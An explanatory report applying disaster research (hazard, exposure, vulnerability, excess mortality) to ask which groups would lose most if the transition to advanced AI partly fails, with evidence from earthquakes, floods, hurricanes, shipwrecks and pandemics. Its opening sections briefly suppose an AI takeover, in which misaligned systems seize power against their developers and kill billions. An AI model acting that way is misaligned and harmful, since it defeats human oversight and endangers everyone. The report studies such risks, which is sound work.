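# Who bears the losses if a transition to advanced AI goes partly wrong

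## What a partly failed AI transition is, and how unequal losses are measured

The transition to advanced AI is the period in which AI systems come to do most of the work that people now do, including much of the work of running companies, armies and governments. The transition partly fails if AI causes mass death, impoverishment or disempowerment but humanity survives. Partial failures range from a region losing electricity for a few weeks to AI systems killing most people and leaving the rest with no say over anything.

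Many past disasters killed some groups at far higher rates than others, and researchers have spent about fifty years working out why. It is less clear how far their findings apply to AI, since some of the ways AI might cause mass death have no precedent.

Suppose that an AI-assisted cyberattack, or a fault in the AI software that balances a power grid, cuts off electricity to thirty million people for three weeks. Water pumps stop, pharmacies run short of insulin and card payments fail, while most people elsewhere in the world only read about it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on the harms AI could do, places regional power outages near the bottom of its scale, among harms that reach thousands or hundreds of thousands of people.

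A larger failure would be an epidemic in which someone uses an AI system to help design a pathogen, and the disease kills several million people before vaccines bring it under control. Whether this is a "catastrophe" depends on the threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, gives more than a million deaths as an example of catastrophic harm, while Grey and Segerie keep the word for events that affect roughly 10% of humanity, which today means more than 800 million people.

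The worst case short of extinction is an AI takeover, in which AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. A takeover could kill billions of people and still leave survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that anyone who predicts extinction needs a separate argument that no one would survive. People live scattered across the planet in very different circumstances, and some might adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. If so, where and how people live would presumably affect who survived.

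An assessment that counts only human extinction would leave out all three of these events. Other schemes partly cover them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety lab Apollo Research, sorts scenarios by severity and by persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has started. It calls an event "bounded" if it does great damage but people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost, and "strict" if it is maximally severe and permanent, as extinction is. A takeover that kills half of humanity and never ends fits neither category well.

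People can lose power without a disaster. In gradual disempowerment, they lose influence over the economy and the state as AI replaces their labour and judgment. Sienicki and Sienicki class this as an existential outcome if it becomes permanent, even if people still live in comfort. This report counts it as a partial failure because humanity survives and one can still ask which people lost the most. Partial failures can also make one another worse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes an "accumulative" path, in which smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

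### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Before the mid-1970s, many researchers treated disasters as accidents of nature. According to *Disaster vulnerability in anthropological perspective* (Faas, 2016), this view became harder to believe as it became clear how much worse disasters were in poor countries than in rich ones. In 1976 the geographers Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner called in an article for taking the "naturalness" out of natural disasters. *Interpretations of Calamity* (1983), edited by Hewitt, then attacked what it called the "dominant view" of research on natural hazards. *At Risk* (Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues, 2003), which first appeared in 1994 and draws on Hewitt, is the standard statement of the alternative. Its central claim is that social systems generate disasters by making some people vulnerable to events that others can withstand.

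The main terms from this literature are hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A hazard is a damaging event or process, such as a flood, an epidemic, a cyberattack or mass job loss. Wisner and colleagues had natural events in mind, but the current definition in *Understanding disaster risk*, on the United Nations reference site PreventionWeb, includes human activity, so the term can apply to AI. Exposure is the share of a group that the hazard reaches. Vulnerability is how badly the hazard harms the people it reaches, given their health, wealth, housing and access to help. Wisner and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include a group's capacity to anticipate a hazard and recover from it.

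Two cases from Wisner and colleagues show that vulnerability matters much more in some disasters than in others. When an earthquake struck Guatemala in 1976, the highest death rates were among slum dwellers in the capital and Mayan Indians in impoverished towns, while the middle class had sturdier houses on safer ground. A journalist called it a "class-quake". In 1986 a cloud of carbon dioxide rose out of Lake Nyos in Cameroon, spread through the surrounding villages and killed 1,700 people in their sleep, rich and poor alike. Lake Nyos is a near-perfect example of an indiscriminate hazard, one against which wealth, position and location give little protection, although people who lived outside the area were safe. Wisner and colleagues consider such events rare.

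### The arithmetic of unequal deaths

For a single event, the number of deaths in a group is a product of three terms:

deaths = population × share exposed × death rate among the exposed

Take two groups of a million people each, facing the same hazard.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share exposed | 50% | 20% |
| People exposed | 500,000 | 200,000 |
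| Death rate among the exposed | 4% | 1% |
| Deaths | 20,000 | 2,000 |

Group A loses ten times as many people as the other group. Exposure accounts for a factor of 2.5 (50% against 20%) and vulnerability for a factor of 4 (4% against 1%), and 2.5 × 4 = 10. Neither difference looks extreme alone, but because the terms multiply, moderate disadvantages at each step can produce a very large gap.

Disaster researchers use similar formulas. Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues, in the book excerpt *Introduction to Vulnerability and Risk*, write risk as hazard times vulnerability, R = H × V, and call this a pseudo-equation. Peduzzi, Dao and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing global exposure and vulnerability towards natural hazards*, give a version that can be estimated, in which expected deaths per year equal the hazard's yearly frequency, times the number of people living in the affected area, times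 a vulnerability score between 0 and 1. They report that the least developed countries had 11% of the world's exposure to natural hazards and 53% of the deaths, while the most developed countries had 15% of the exposure and 1.8% of the deaths. Deaths relative to exposure were therefore about forty times higher in the least developed countries, and this ratio measures vulnerability alone.

The same researchers also fitted the model to tropical cyclones in 34 countries between 1980 and 2000. Exposure, income per head and the share of land under crops together accounted for 81% of the variation in deaths (on a logarithmic scale). By their estimates, doubling a country's income per head goes with about 31% fewer deaths, and doubling its exposure goes with about 54% more. The simple formula would predict 100% more deaths when exposure doubles; the increase may be smaller because countries frequently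 hit by cyclones learn to prepare. Hurricane Mitch in 1998 was so much more intense than the other storms that the model badly underestimated the deaths in Honduras and Nicaragua, and Peduzzi and colleagues dropped both countries. The model's poor fit to the most extreme event in the data is a problem for anyone who wants to extend such models to AI.

The arithmetic is also an unreliable guide to causes because, as Faas points out, exposure is often itself a result of vulnerability. People settle in dangerous places when they cannot afford safe ones. After eruptions of the Tungurahua volcano in Ecuador, the largest state resettlement programmes moved smallholders into new houses without farmland, and many travelled back and forth to their fields below the crater because they had no other way to make a living. In the worked example, poverty could therefore contribute to both the 2.5 and the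 4. Faas also reports that critics find vulnerability hard to measure consistently across places, and that they object to the concept because it can make people look like passive victims and whole regions look backward. Measuring vulnerability separately, as the death rate among exposed people, solves part of the measurement problem but does not explain why the rate is high.

### Comparing groups and counting deaths

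Relative risk is one group's chance of dying divided by another's. In the example, 2% of Group A and 0.2% of Group B die, so the relative risk is 10 and the absolute difference is 1.8 percentage points. Both figures are useful because a relative risk of 10 matters little if the two chances are one in a million and one in ten million.

A group's death rate is easy to confuse with its share of the deaths, which also depends on the group's size. Group A suffers 91% of the deaths in the example. If Group B had twenty million members instead of one million and nothing else changed, it would lose 40,000 people, and Group A's share of the deaths would fall to a third. Most of the victims would then come from the safer group, although each member of Group A would still be ten times as likely to die. Peduzzi and colleagues had the same problem when they ranked countries. Counting deaths always puts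 China and India at the top, while counting the percentage killed puts small islands there, so they combined the two measures.

Relative risk is also harder to interpret when a hazard kills most people. If the hazard reaches everybody in both groups, the exposure gap disappears and the relative risk drops from 10 to 4. If it kills 90% of one group and 99% of the other, the relative risk of dying is only 1.1, even though the first group is ten times as likely to survive. For a takeover that leaves survivors, the survival ratio may be more informative, and an assessment that reports only deaths would miss it.

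All of this assumes that the deaths were counted correctly. Wisner and colleagues report that the toll of the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California is 33 if one counts only people who died of earthquake injuries, 57 by the county coroner's definition, and more than 150 if one counts the deaths for which the federal emergency agency paid benefits. Much of the difficulty in counting comes from indirect deaths, which are caused by the disruption after an event, often months or years later. Examples include a dialysis patient who dies in the second week of a blackout and a child who dies of malnutrition after a parent's employer has closed.

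Excess mortality is the number of deaths above what would have been expected without the event, so analysts can estimate it without classifying each death. If 10,000 people die in a region in a normal winter and 13,000 die in the winter of a long blackout, excess mortality is 3,000, however the deaths were recorded. The main weakness is that nobody can observe the expected number. Analysts should compare the world with the disaster to the world without it, but they usually have to compare deaths before and after it instead.

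Comparing excess mortality across groups requires a separate baseline for each. If the normal death rate is 20 per thousand among the old and 5 per thousand among the young, and a disaster raises these rates to 25 and 8, the old have more excess deaths per thousand (5 against 3), but the young have a larger proportional rise (60% against 25%). Which group did worse therefore depends on whether the comparison uses absolute or proportional increases.

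Counts of the dead also miss some groups more than others. Wisner and colleagues note that births and deaths often go unrecorded in remote villages and crowded squatter settlements, so a disaster can kill people of whom no government had a record. For droughts and famines in the twentieth century, they replaced an official toll of around 18 million with their own estimate of 70 million, partly because governments hid famines and partly because officials recorded deaths in feeding camps but missed people who died at home. Measuring losses in money gives more weight to losses in rich countries. According to PreventionWeb, high-income countries bear most of the economic losses from disasters in absolute terms, while the human toll falls overwhelmingly on low- and middle-income countries. Stix and colleagues used economic impact to approximate how severe a loss of control would be, which is reasonable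 for ranking events by size but would be misleading about who suffers.

### Whether everyone would lose alike

Some people who worry about AI takeover doubt that its losses would be unequal. They see no plausible way for a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, to hurt only the poor. They compare a takeover to a full-scale nuclear war, in which privilege would not help anybody very much. On this view, exposure in the formula would be close to 100% for every group, and the death rate among the exposed would barely vary. They also argue that once AI can do every task as well as a person, programmers and coal miners will both be unemployed.

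Singh and Vale state the opposing view most clearly in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, a guest essay for the AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. They argue that what counts as an existential risk depends on exposure and vulnerability as well as the nature of the threat. A shock that a rich country absorbs could end a way of life somewhere else. They point to autonomous weapons that northern countries develop and armed forces use in places such as Libya, to call-centre workers who may lose their jobs to chatbots in the Philippines, where the safety net is thin, and to the mining and electronic waste from AI hardware.

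Singh and Vale also claim that these present harms are as large and as morally significant as those that writers on superintelligence predict. The essay does not establish this. It gives no death tolls to compare with even the epidemic described above, and its 2021 call-centre figures show how often companies used bots, not how many people lost work. The more modest claim, that the same AI-caused shock would do much more damage in some places than in others, does not depend on the comparison with superintelligence and is much easier to accept.

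The argument for equal danger also has a gap. A takeover very likely would not hurt only the poor, but death rates could still differ tenfold. In the example, Group B still loses 2,000 people. The difference hardly matters for extinction, which would kill everyone in every group. For anything less, equal danger is an empirical claim about how large a failure must be, and of what kind, before money, position and distance stop protecting people. A three-week blackout is probably not nearly severe enough. An engineered epidemic is harder to judge, because a rich country could close its borders and buy the first vaccines but might do both too late.

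## Who dies in natural disasters and shipwrecks

The long record of natural disasters shows how far money and good government protect people. According to PreventionWeb's *Poverty & Death*, natural hazards killed 1.35 million people in the twenty years to 2015, more than half of them in earthquakes. The poorest countries lost the most people per disaster and per 100,000 inhabitants.

### National income and institutions

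Rich countries had about as many natural disasters as poor ones from 1980 to 2002, but fewer people died in them. *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Kahn 2005) found this using annual deaths in 73 countries. The data cover more than 4,000 disasters and over 800,000 deaths, according to an account of the paper on the Australian news site Crikey. Fourteen major earthquakes in India killed 32,117 people over the period, or about 2,300 each, while eighteen in the United States killed 143, or about 8 each.

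Disaster deaths depend on location as well as income, since an earthquake under a desert kills fewer people than one under a city, so comparing two countries cannot show that income made the difference. Kahn therefore used regression to estimate how deaths vary with income among countries that are alike on the other measures in the model, including geography and the quality of institutions. For a country of 100 million people, the model predicts 764 fewer deaths a year at an income of $14,000 per head than at $2,000. That averages only about 8 fewer deaths per million people per year, but a poor country might lose few people for a decade and then tens of thousands in a day.

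Kahn calls economic development "implicit insurance" against natural shocks. Rich countries have sturdier buildings, earlier warnings, and better emergency services and hospitals, and they would want most of these even if disasters never happened. Some of this protection would carry over to new hazards from AI. Good hospitals would help in an engineered epidemic as well as after an earthquake, but building codes would help only with the earthquake.

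Democracies and countries with better institutions also lost fewer people in Kahn's data. This is likely because voters can punish governments that fail to protect them, and because corrupt officials in countries with weaker institutions let builders ignore safety rules. However, *Government Repression and the Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Costa 2012) raises the possibility that repressive governments report fewer deaths than occurred. If they do, the true advantage of democracies is larger than measured.

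The 2010 earthquake in Chile, at magnitude 8.8, released roughly 500 times as much energy as the magnitude 7.0 earthquake in Haiti the same year. *The Economics of Natural Disasters* (Cavallo and Noy, 2010) puts the deaths at 200,000 to 250,000 in Haiti and under 1,000 in Chile. Chile, unlike Haiti, had enforced strict building codes for decades.

This contrast is somewhat weaker than it looks. The Haitian earthquake began about 25 kilometres from the crowded capital, while the Chilean one began off the coast, about 100 kilometres from the nearest large city, so the two populations differed in their exposure to violent shaking as well as in their vulnerability. The Haitian toll is also very uncertain. A year after the earthquake, the prime minister announced a revised figure of 316,000. *Haitian Death Toll Reveals Vulnerability of Poor Countries to Natural Disasters* (McCarthy, 2011) puts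 this at nearly 3.5% of the population. A draft report for the US Agency for International Development later that year estimated between 46,000 and 85,000 deaths. Even the lowest estimate is more than forty times the Chilean toll.

Kahn found that ethnically diverse countries lost fewer people, the opposite of what theory predicted. In a comment also titled *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, Yamamura (2012) argues that Kahn used the wrong measure. Kahn's measure, ethnic fractionalization, is the chance that two random citizens belong to different groups, so it is high in a country of twenty small groups. Ethnic polarization is highest in a country with two large groups. Yamamura found that deaths rose with polarization but not with fractionalization. Yamamura does not dispute Kahn's results on income or democracy.

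Cevik and Jalles (2023), in *Corruption Kills*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, studied 135 countries between 1980 and 2020. They found that more corruption went with more disaster deaths per head in developing countries but not in advanced economies. Income had no statistically significant effect. This does not contradict Kahn, because their model compares each country with itself over time, so slow-changing income differences between countries, such as Haiti and Chile, contribute very little to the result.

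The size of the corruption effect is doubtful. Cevik and Jalles write that the gap between the least and most corrupt countries implies six times as many deaths. But their main estimate is that one more point on their corruption index, which runs from 0 to 6, goes with about 2% more deaths, so six points would mean only about 13% more. They also capped the most extreme values in the data so that a few huge disasters would not dominate the estimates. This is normal statistical practice, but it makes the study a poor guide to the largest disasters. Peduzzi and colleagues' study has a similar limitation because they dropped the two countries that Hurricane Mitch hit hardest.

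### Income inequality and flood deaths

Lindersson and colleagues (2023), in *The wider the gap between rich and poor the higher the flood mortality*, asked whether a country's income distribution matters for flood deaths as well as its average income. They studied 573 major floods in 67 middle- and high-income countries between 1990 and 2018, and measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 100 if one person has all of it.

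In the raw data, the death rate was 26 times higher in the third of floods that hit the most unequal countries than in the third that hit the most equal ones. It was 22 times higher in the poorest third than in the richest. Because unequal countries tend to be poorer, Lindersson and colleagues then estimated the effects of inequality and income together, adjusting for the number of people living in the flooded districts, the age of the population and several other factors. A 3-point rise in the Gini index was associated with 16% more deaths (95% confidence interval 1% to 33%), and average income no longer had a significant effect.

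The adjusted result is much smaller than the raw comparison suggests. If the 16% applies at every step, a country with a Gini index of 48 would have about 2.4 times as many flood deaths as an otherwise similar country at 30. The confidence interval nearly includes zero. The study does not establish that average income offers no protection, because income and inequality are hard to separate when they move together, and the study left out low-income countries, where a lack of resources is likely to matter most.

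Inequality could plausibly increase deaths from disasters. Poor people may be unable to afford to evacuate, and governments may build levees around expensive neighbourhoods first. When the remains of Hurricane Ida flooded New York, one of the richest cities in the world, in 2021, several people drowned in illegal basement apartments. But the study compares countries and has no data on the income of the people who died, so its finding is consistent with the view that the poor die first but doesn't establish it. An unequal country might lose more people at every level of income because, for example, its emergency services are worse.

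The data have two other weaknesses. Lindersson and colleagues counted everyone living in an affected district as potentially exposed, whether or not the water reached them, and did not measure how severe each flood was. The disaster database also leaves out floods that did little harm. If well-prepared countries often keep floods from becoming disasters, the analysis would miss many of those successes and understate how much preparation helps.

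### Deaths in the years after a storm

All of these studies rely on official death tolls, which mostly cover people who drowned or were crushed. Young and Hsiang (2024), in *Mortality caused by tropical cyclones in the United States*, tried to estimate the deaths these tolls miss, using the 501 hurricanes and tropical storms that affected the mainland United States between 1930 and 2015. Government records attribute an average of 24 deaths to each storm, but Young and Hsiang estimate that the average storm led to between 7,000 and 11,000 excess deaths, spread over almost 15 years. Together, the storms would account for 3.2% to 5.1% of all deaths in the mainland United States.

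For each storm, Young and Hsiang reconstructed the maximum wind speed at every point on the ground and averaged it over each state's land area. They compared these averages with each state's monthly death rates from 1950 to 2015. Because a storm's effects may last for years, a state such as Florida is usually still affected by several old storms when a new one arrives. Young and Hsiang separated the overlapping effects with a technique called deconvolution. They assumed that every storm produces the same pattern of extra deaths over time, scaled by its wind speed, and looked for the pattern that best reproduces the recorded death rates when the effects of all the storms are added together.

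The model also controls for permanent differences between states, each state's seasons and long-term trends, nationwide shocks such as influenza, and the effect of temperature. After these adjustments, the rise in deaths peaks almost six years after landfall and fades after about fourteen. For an average storm, it adds up to 37 extra deaths per 100,000 people in each affected state.

By a rough calculation, the storm raises monthly deaths by about 0.3%, which is too little for any doctor or official to notice. In a state of five million people, 37 deaths per 100,000 is 1,850 deaths over 172 months, or about 11 a month. At a typical US death rate, such a state would lose about 3,750 people a month anyway. Because the effect is so small, a slight error in the model, repeated over many years and states, could add thousands of deaths to the estimate or remove them.

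Young and Hsiang checked for such errors by randomly reassigning the storms between states, between dates and in two other ways, running the model a thousand times for each. These fake storms should have no effect on deaths, and on average the model estimated none. This is good evidence that the result does not come from a general bias in the model toward attributing deaths to storms, but weaker evidence against some other cause of death that follows real storms in particular.

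*Nature*, which published the study, released the referees' reports in a *Peer Review File* (2024). One referee objected that the first draft assumed storms strike at random, when June in Texas is not comparable to August in North Carolina. The same referee also objected to statewide averages, because North Carolina's coast is much more exposed than its mountains and has a different population. The published model allows for each state's seasons, which answers much of the first objection. The second is harder to address because death records for smaller areas do not go back far enough. Another referee thought the estimate was, if anything, too low, because people whose lives a storm has wrecked often move to another state, where their later deaths are not counted in the total.

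Parks, Kontis and colleagues (2023) provide a partial check on Young and Hsiang's figure in *Short-term excess mortality following tropical cyclones in the United States*. They used county records from 1988 to 2019 and counted excess deaths only in the month of a storm and the month after. They found about 18,700 in the places and years where they were most confident of an increase. That is an average of about 170 for each of the 109 storms strong enough to be included, a tiny fraction of Young and Hsiang's figure.

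The two results disagree almost entirely about deaths in later years. In Young and Hsiang's model, only about 1% of the excess deaths, or roughly 100 per storm, occur in the first two months. Parks and colleagues did not study later years, when a storm's effect is hardest to distinguish from everything else that happens in a state. Official counts clearly miss many deaths even in the short term. They record 97 for Hurricane Irma in 2017, whereas Parks and colleagues estimate about 1,200, and the gap was larger still after Hurricane Maria the same year. It seems well established that indirect deaths can far outnumber direct ones, but the evidence that they do so by a factor of several hundred comes only from Young and Hsiang's study. They write that they first took the result for a calculation error.

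Nobody yet knows what would cause the later deaths. Young and Hsiang suggest that families may spend their savings on repairs and then have less for health care, that younger relatives may move away from old people who depended on them, and that states may cut health budgets to pay for rebuilding. Pollution and long-term stress are other possible causes. Most of the excess deaths fall into a broad "other" category that includes diabetes, suicide and sudden infant death, so the recorded causes do little to narrow the possibilities.

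Several of these mechanisms involve money and care rather than wind, so a long blackout or a wave of business failures could also set them off. If so, a death toll that covered only the first month after an AI failure might miss most of the victims.

Infants had the highest estimated risk. Per unit of wind speed, the excess deaths over 172 months were 50 per 100,000 among infants, 23 among people aged 65 and over, and 2.5 among people aged 1 to 44. Infants made up only 14% of the deaths because there are few of them, while people aged 65 and over made up 46%. Almost all the infants who died had not been conceived when the storm struck, so they presumably died because their families or local services were worse off than they would have been without it. Young and Hsiang attribute a quarter of all infant deaths in the period to storms, a remarkable claim and perhaps the part of the study that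 most needs replication.

For each unit of wind speed, storms caused 13.5 excess deaths per 100,000 Black Americans and 4.2 per 100,000 white Americans, so the risk was about three times as high for Black Americans. Black Americans are also more likely to live in the southeast, where storms are common. Young and Hsiang attribute 15.6% of all Black deaths and 3.1% of all white deaths to storms, taking into account both where people live and their risk at a given wind speed. White Americans still accounted for 66% of the excess deaths because there are more of them.

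The relative risk of 3 is uncertain for two reasons. First, the estimate for Black Americans has a wide margin of error, and if the two estimates are independent, the difference between them is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Second, the method assigns everyone in a state the same wind speed. One referee pointed out that housing discrimination pushed many Black coastal communities into flood-prone areas with weak protection, so some of what looks like greater vulnerability may be greater exposure within the state.

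Parks and colleagues report that 57% of the excess deaths after hurricane-force winds were in the most socially vulnerable third of US counties, and only 6% in the least vulnerable third. But these are shares of deaths, and storms strike the most vulnerable counties more often, so part of the gap reflects exposure.

Experience with storms also seems to reduce deaths. In the quarter of affected states with the fewest storms, a storm of a given strength caused about three times as many excess deaths as in the other affected states. Perhaps states that are hit regularly build and plan for storms. No country has comparable experience with large AI failures, so even rich countries might be less well protected than their record with hurricanes suggests.

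### Women and men

Good studies appear to disagree on whether disasters kill more women or more men. Few countries record disaster deaths by sex, so Neumayer and Plümper (2007), in *The Gendered Nature of Natural Disasters*, looked at life expectancy. Women live longer than men in almost every country. In a sample of up to 141 countries from 1981 to 2002, disasters shortened women's lives more than men's on average, which narrowed the gap. The effect was stronger for disasters that killed a larger share of the population and weaker where women had higher social and economic status.

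This last finding is the main evidence that the cause is largely social, since women's status should make little difference if they died more often simply because they have less physical strength. Neumayer and Plümper point to how people live. In some places girls do not learn to swim or climb trees, women stay indoors with small children, and their clothes make it hard to run. When food and medicine run short after a disaster, families may give boys and men more. Men's work can also keep them out of danger. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 passed almost unnoticed under fishing boats in deep water and then struck the villages where the fishermen's wives and children were.

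*Differential mortality patterns from hydro-meteorological disasters* (Zagheni, Muttarak and Striessnig, 2015) used the causes of death that countries report by age and sex, and found that men die at higher rates than women in floods and storms. Men are more exposed because they are more likely to work outdoors, drive through floodwater or take part in rescues.

Both results can be true because the studies measure different deaths in different places. Countries with good cause-of-death records tend to be richer and to give women higher status, and Neumayer and Plümper would expect women there to have little or no disadvantage. These records also miss most indirect deaths, since a doctor who certifies a death from infection or heart disease rarely mentions a flood two months earlier. Life expectancy includes such deaths if they appear in a country's mortality data.

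The size of the disaster also matters. Suppose a country has 99 ordinary floods, each of which kills six men and four women, and one storm surge that kills 40,000 men and 60,000 women at home. More men than women die in 99 of the 100 disasters, but women make up about 60% of the dead. A study of typical floods and a study of total deaths would both be correct, despite reaching opposite conclusions.

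For very large disasters, Neumayer and Plümper's evidence is probably the more relevant of the two. But women have usually survived famines and many epidemics better than men, so they would not necessarily do worse in every kind of mass-death event. Who does worse depends largely on whether the hazard kills through drowning, hunger or disease, and on who is at home when it arrives.

### Who survives a shipwreck

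Shipwrecks avoid some of the problems with disaster data, because everyone on board faces the same sinking ship and passenger and crew lists often show who lived and who died. Elinder and Erixson (2012), in *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters*, assembled records for 18 shipwrecks between 1852 and 2011, with more than 15,000 people on board. They tested the belief, based largely on the *Titanic*, that men let women and children go first and that crews put passengers before themselves.

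Shipwreck records mostly contradict the belief that women and children are saved first. The survival rate was 17.9% for women and 34.6% for men. Men were thus almost twice as likely to survive, although women were only about 1.3 times as likely to die. Women survived at a higher rate than men on only two of the ships, HMS *Birkenhead* in 1852 and the *Titanic* in 1912. Where the records identify children, they had the lowest survival rate.

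Crew members also had a survival advantage of 18.7 percentage points over passengers. Elinder and Erixson suggest that the crew often learned of the danger earlier, was trained for emergencies, and knew the ship well enough to find a way out and launch the boats. Physical strength may have helped too, as most crew members were men of working age.

This may be the closest historical parallel to a fast-moving AI failure. Staff at AI companies, and the officials they brief, would probably hear of a serious problem first and know best which systems to avoid. This advantage would depend more on position than on income, so a wealthy person with no connection to the field might not have it. The parallel fails if the danger begins inside the companies, or if there is nowhere safer to go.

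When the *Titanic* sank, 62% of first-class passengers survived, compared with 25% of third-class passengers, according to the British inquiry. First-class passengers could reach the lifeboats faster because their cabins were closer to the boat deck, while many third-class passengers had to find their way up through an unfamiliar ship.

Women's survival disadvantage was smaller when the captain ordered that women and children go first. Elinder and Erixson found no sign that social norms had more effect when a ship sank slowly. On the *Titanic*, the captain gave the order and his officers enforced it. The order outweighed class to some extent, since 46% of third-class women survived, compared with 33% of first-class men. The crew had a lower survival rate than the passengers, 24% against 38%.

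## Epidemics and food shortages

An epidemic lasts for months or years, while a ship sinks in hours, so money and position have more time to affect who catches the disease, how ill they become and what treatment they can get. Work and housing largely determine who catches it. A bus driver meets more people than someone who works from home, and a family of eight in two rooms cannot isolate a sick child. *Influenza Pandemics in Singapore, a Tropical, Globally Connected City* reports that in 1918, Europeans and better-off Asians in Singapore caught influenza less often than poorer residents did. How ill people become depends on their age, earlier health and immunity, and their treatment depends on hospitals, vaccines and money.

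In the formula for unequal deaths, infection is the exposure term, while severity and treatment together make up vulnerability. Poverty nearly always raises the risk of infection and worsens treatment. Its effect on severity is less predictable, because poor countries have young populations and many diseases mainly kill the old.

### The Black Death

The Black Death, the plague epidemic of 1347 to 1352, is the usual example of a disease that killed rich and poor alike. *Epidemics, inequality and poverty in preindustrial and early industrial times* (Alfani) estimates that it killed about half the population of Europe and the Mediterranean. *Mortality Risk and Survival in the Aftermath of the Medieval Black Death* (DeWitte, 2014) puts the European share at 30% to 50%. When this many people die, no group's death rate can be many times the average.

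Skeletons from a London plague cemetery suggest that older adults and people already in poor health were moderately more likely to die. *Frailty and survival in the 1918 influenza pandemic* (Wissler and DeWitte, 2023) cites an estimate that people with lesions on the shin bone, a sign of earlier illness or injury, were about 50% more likely to die. Alfani notes that this kind of frailty depended much more on age than on wealth.

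Location may have mattered more. Farmland grows wild when farmers die, so pollen in old lake beds gives a rough record of how many people a region lost. *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe* reports samples from 261 lakes and wetlands, which indicate that the plague devastated some regions and had little or no effect on others. An epidemic that kills indiscriminately within a town can therefore still affect regions very unevenly.

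Wealth gave more protection in later plagues. London's outbreaks between 1560 and 1665 usually began in the poorest districts, and people in the richest parishes were less likely to die. In Nonantola, Italy, in 1630, the risk of death rose with household size. Poor taxpayers in Dijon died at higher rates in 1400 only if they had registered recently, according to *Mortality and demographic recovery in early post-black death epidemics*. Death rates were also higher among recent arrivals without relatives in the city, perhaps because nobody looked after them.

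Even so, the worst outbreaks reached the elite. Plague killed 40% of the members of Genoa's governing councils in 1656–57. It killed close to 20% of Venice's Great Council in 1630, when about 40% of the people in the Venetian Republic died. If the Venetian figures are comparable, belonging to the ruling class roughly halved the risk of death.

Alfani also warns that measures of inequality after an epidemic can be misleading. The share of relatively poor households in the Venetian Republic fell from 19.4% to 11.6% between 1600 and 1650, but it may have fallen because poor families became richer or because they died.

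### The 1918 influenza

Estimates of deaths from the 1918 influenza range from about 25 million to 100 million. Even the highest estimate is a much smaller share of the population than the Black Death killed, so death rates could vary more between groups. In *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality* (2006), Murray, Lopez and colleagues calculated excess mortality wherever good death records existed, which included 27 countries, 24 US states and 9 Indian provinces (CIDRAP News, *Study*, 2006). The epidemic killed 0.25% of the population in Wisconsin and 7.8% in India's Central Provinces and Berar, a 31-fold difference.

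Income per head explained about half of the variation in death rates. A 10% higher income was associated with 9% to 10% fewer deaths, so doubling income would roughly halve the death rate. In Peduzzi and colleagues' model of tropical cyclones, doubling income was associated with only 31% fewer deaths. Doctors in 1918 had no antibiotics and no effective influenza vaccine, so the advantage of richer populations must have come from something more basic. Murray and colleagues suggest nutrition, other illnesses, living conditions and simple nursing care.

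The study then applied the 1918 pattern to the world of 2004. It estimated that a similar epidemic would kill about 62 million people, 96% in developing countries and only 297,000 in the United States. The US health department had estimated 1.9 million American deaths. The epidemiologist Michael Osterholm doubted that rich countries would do so well, because they have almost no spare hospital capacity and import most of their medicines. He also thought that people used to subsistence farming might cope better if food ran short. In a commentary on the study, Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London called the low mortality predicted for rich countries "perhaps a rather optimistic conclusion."

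COVID-19 partly supports the sceptics. In *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) estimate that the United States had 932,000 excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. That is three times the number Murray and colleagues predicted for their imagined influenza pandemic, even though COVID-19 killed a far smaller share of the world's population than that pandemic would. Part of the reason is that COVID-19 mainly killed old people, and the United States has many of them. But it is hard to believe that a true repeat of 1918 would kill fewer Americans than COVID-19 did.

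The most unusual feature of the 1918 influenza was the age of its victims. According to *1918 Influenza*, nearly half of those who died were between 20 and 40, and people under 65 accounted for more than 99% of the excess deaths.

It also narrowed the racial gap in death rates in US cities. Eiermann, Wrigley-Field and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Disparities in Mortality During the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*, found that nonwhite residents died of influenza and pneumonia at 2.33 times the white rate in 1910–1917, but only 1.35 times in 1918. Their figures for people aged 10 to 39 show what happened:

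| Deaths per 100,000, ages 10 to 39 | Nonwhite | White | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the epidemic | 156 | 42 | 3.7 | 114 |
| 1918 | 732 | 627 | 1.2 | 105 |
| Increase | 576 | 585 | 1.0 | −9 |

The epidemic added almost the same number of deaths per 100,000 to each group, so the absolute difference hardly changed. The ratio fell sharply because the white rate had been so low before. In this age group, then, the disease was almost indiscriminate, even though some cities ran whites-only hospitals.

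Eiermann and colleagues found no sign that segregation or school closures explained the result. They tentatively attribute it to immunity. Nonwhite residents may have been more likely to catch a milder form of the virus in the spring of 1918, which would have protected them in the autumn. Or white residents may have been more likely to be exposed in childhood to an earlier influenza strain that left them vulnerable to this one. Either would be an accident of biology and migration that nobody could have predicted from income or housing.

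Wissler and DeWitte used skeletons from Cleveland to test whether the epidemic killed healthy and sickly young adults equally, as many doctors at the time believed. They estimate that people with active shin lesions had 2.7 times the risk of death of people whose lesions had partly healed. The evidence is thin because the comparison included only 48 people who died during the epidemic, left out everyone without lesions, and passed only a lenient test of statistical significance.

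### COVID-19

COVID-19 killed far more people than governments counted. Msemburi and colleagues estimate 14.8 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, when countries reported 5.4 million deaths from the disease. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* gives 22.1 million excess deaths for 2020 to 2023.

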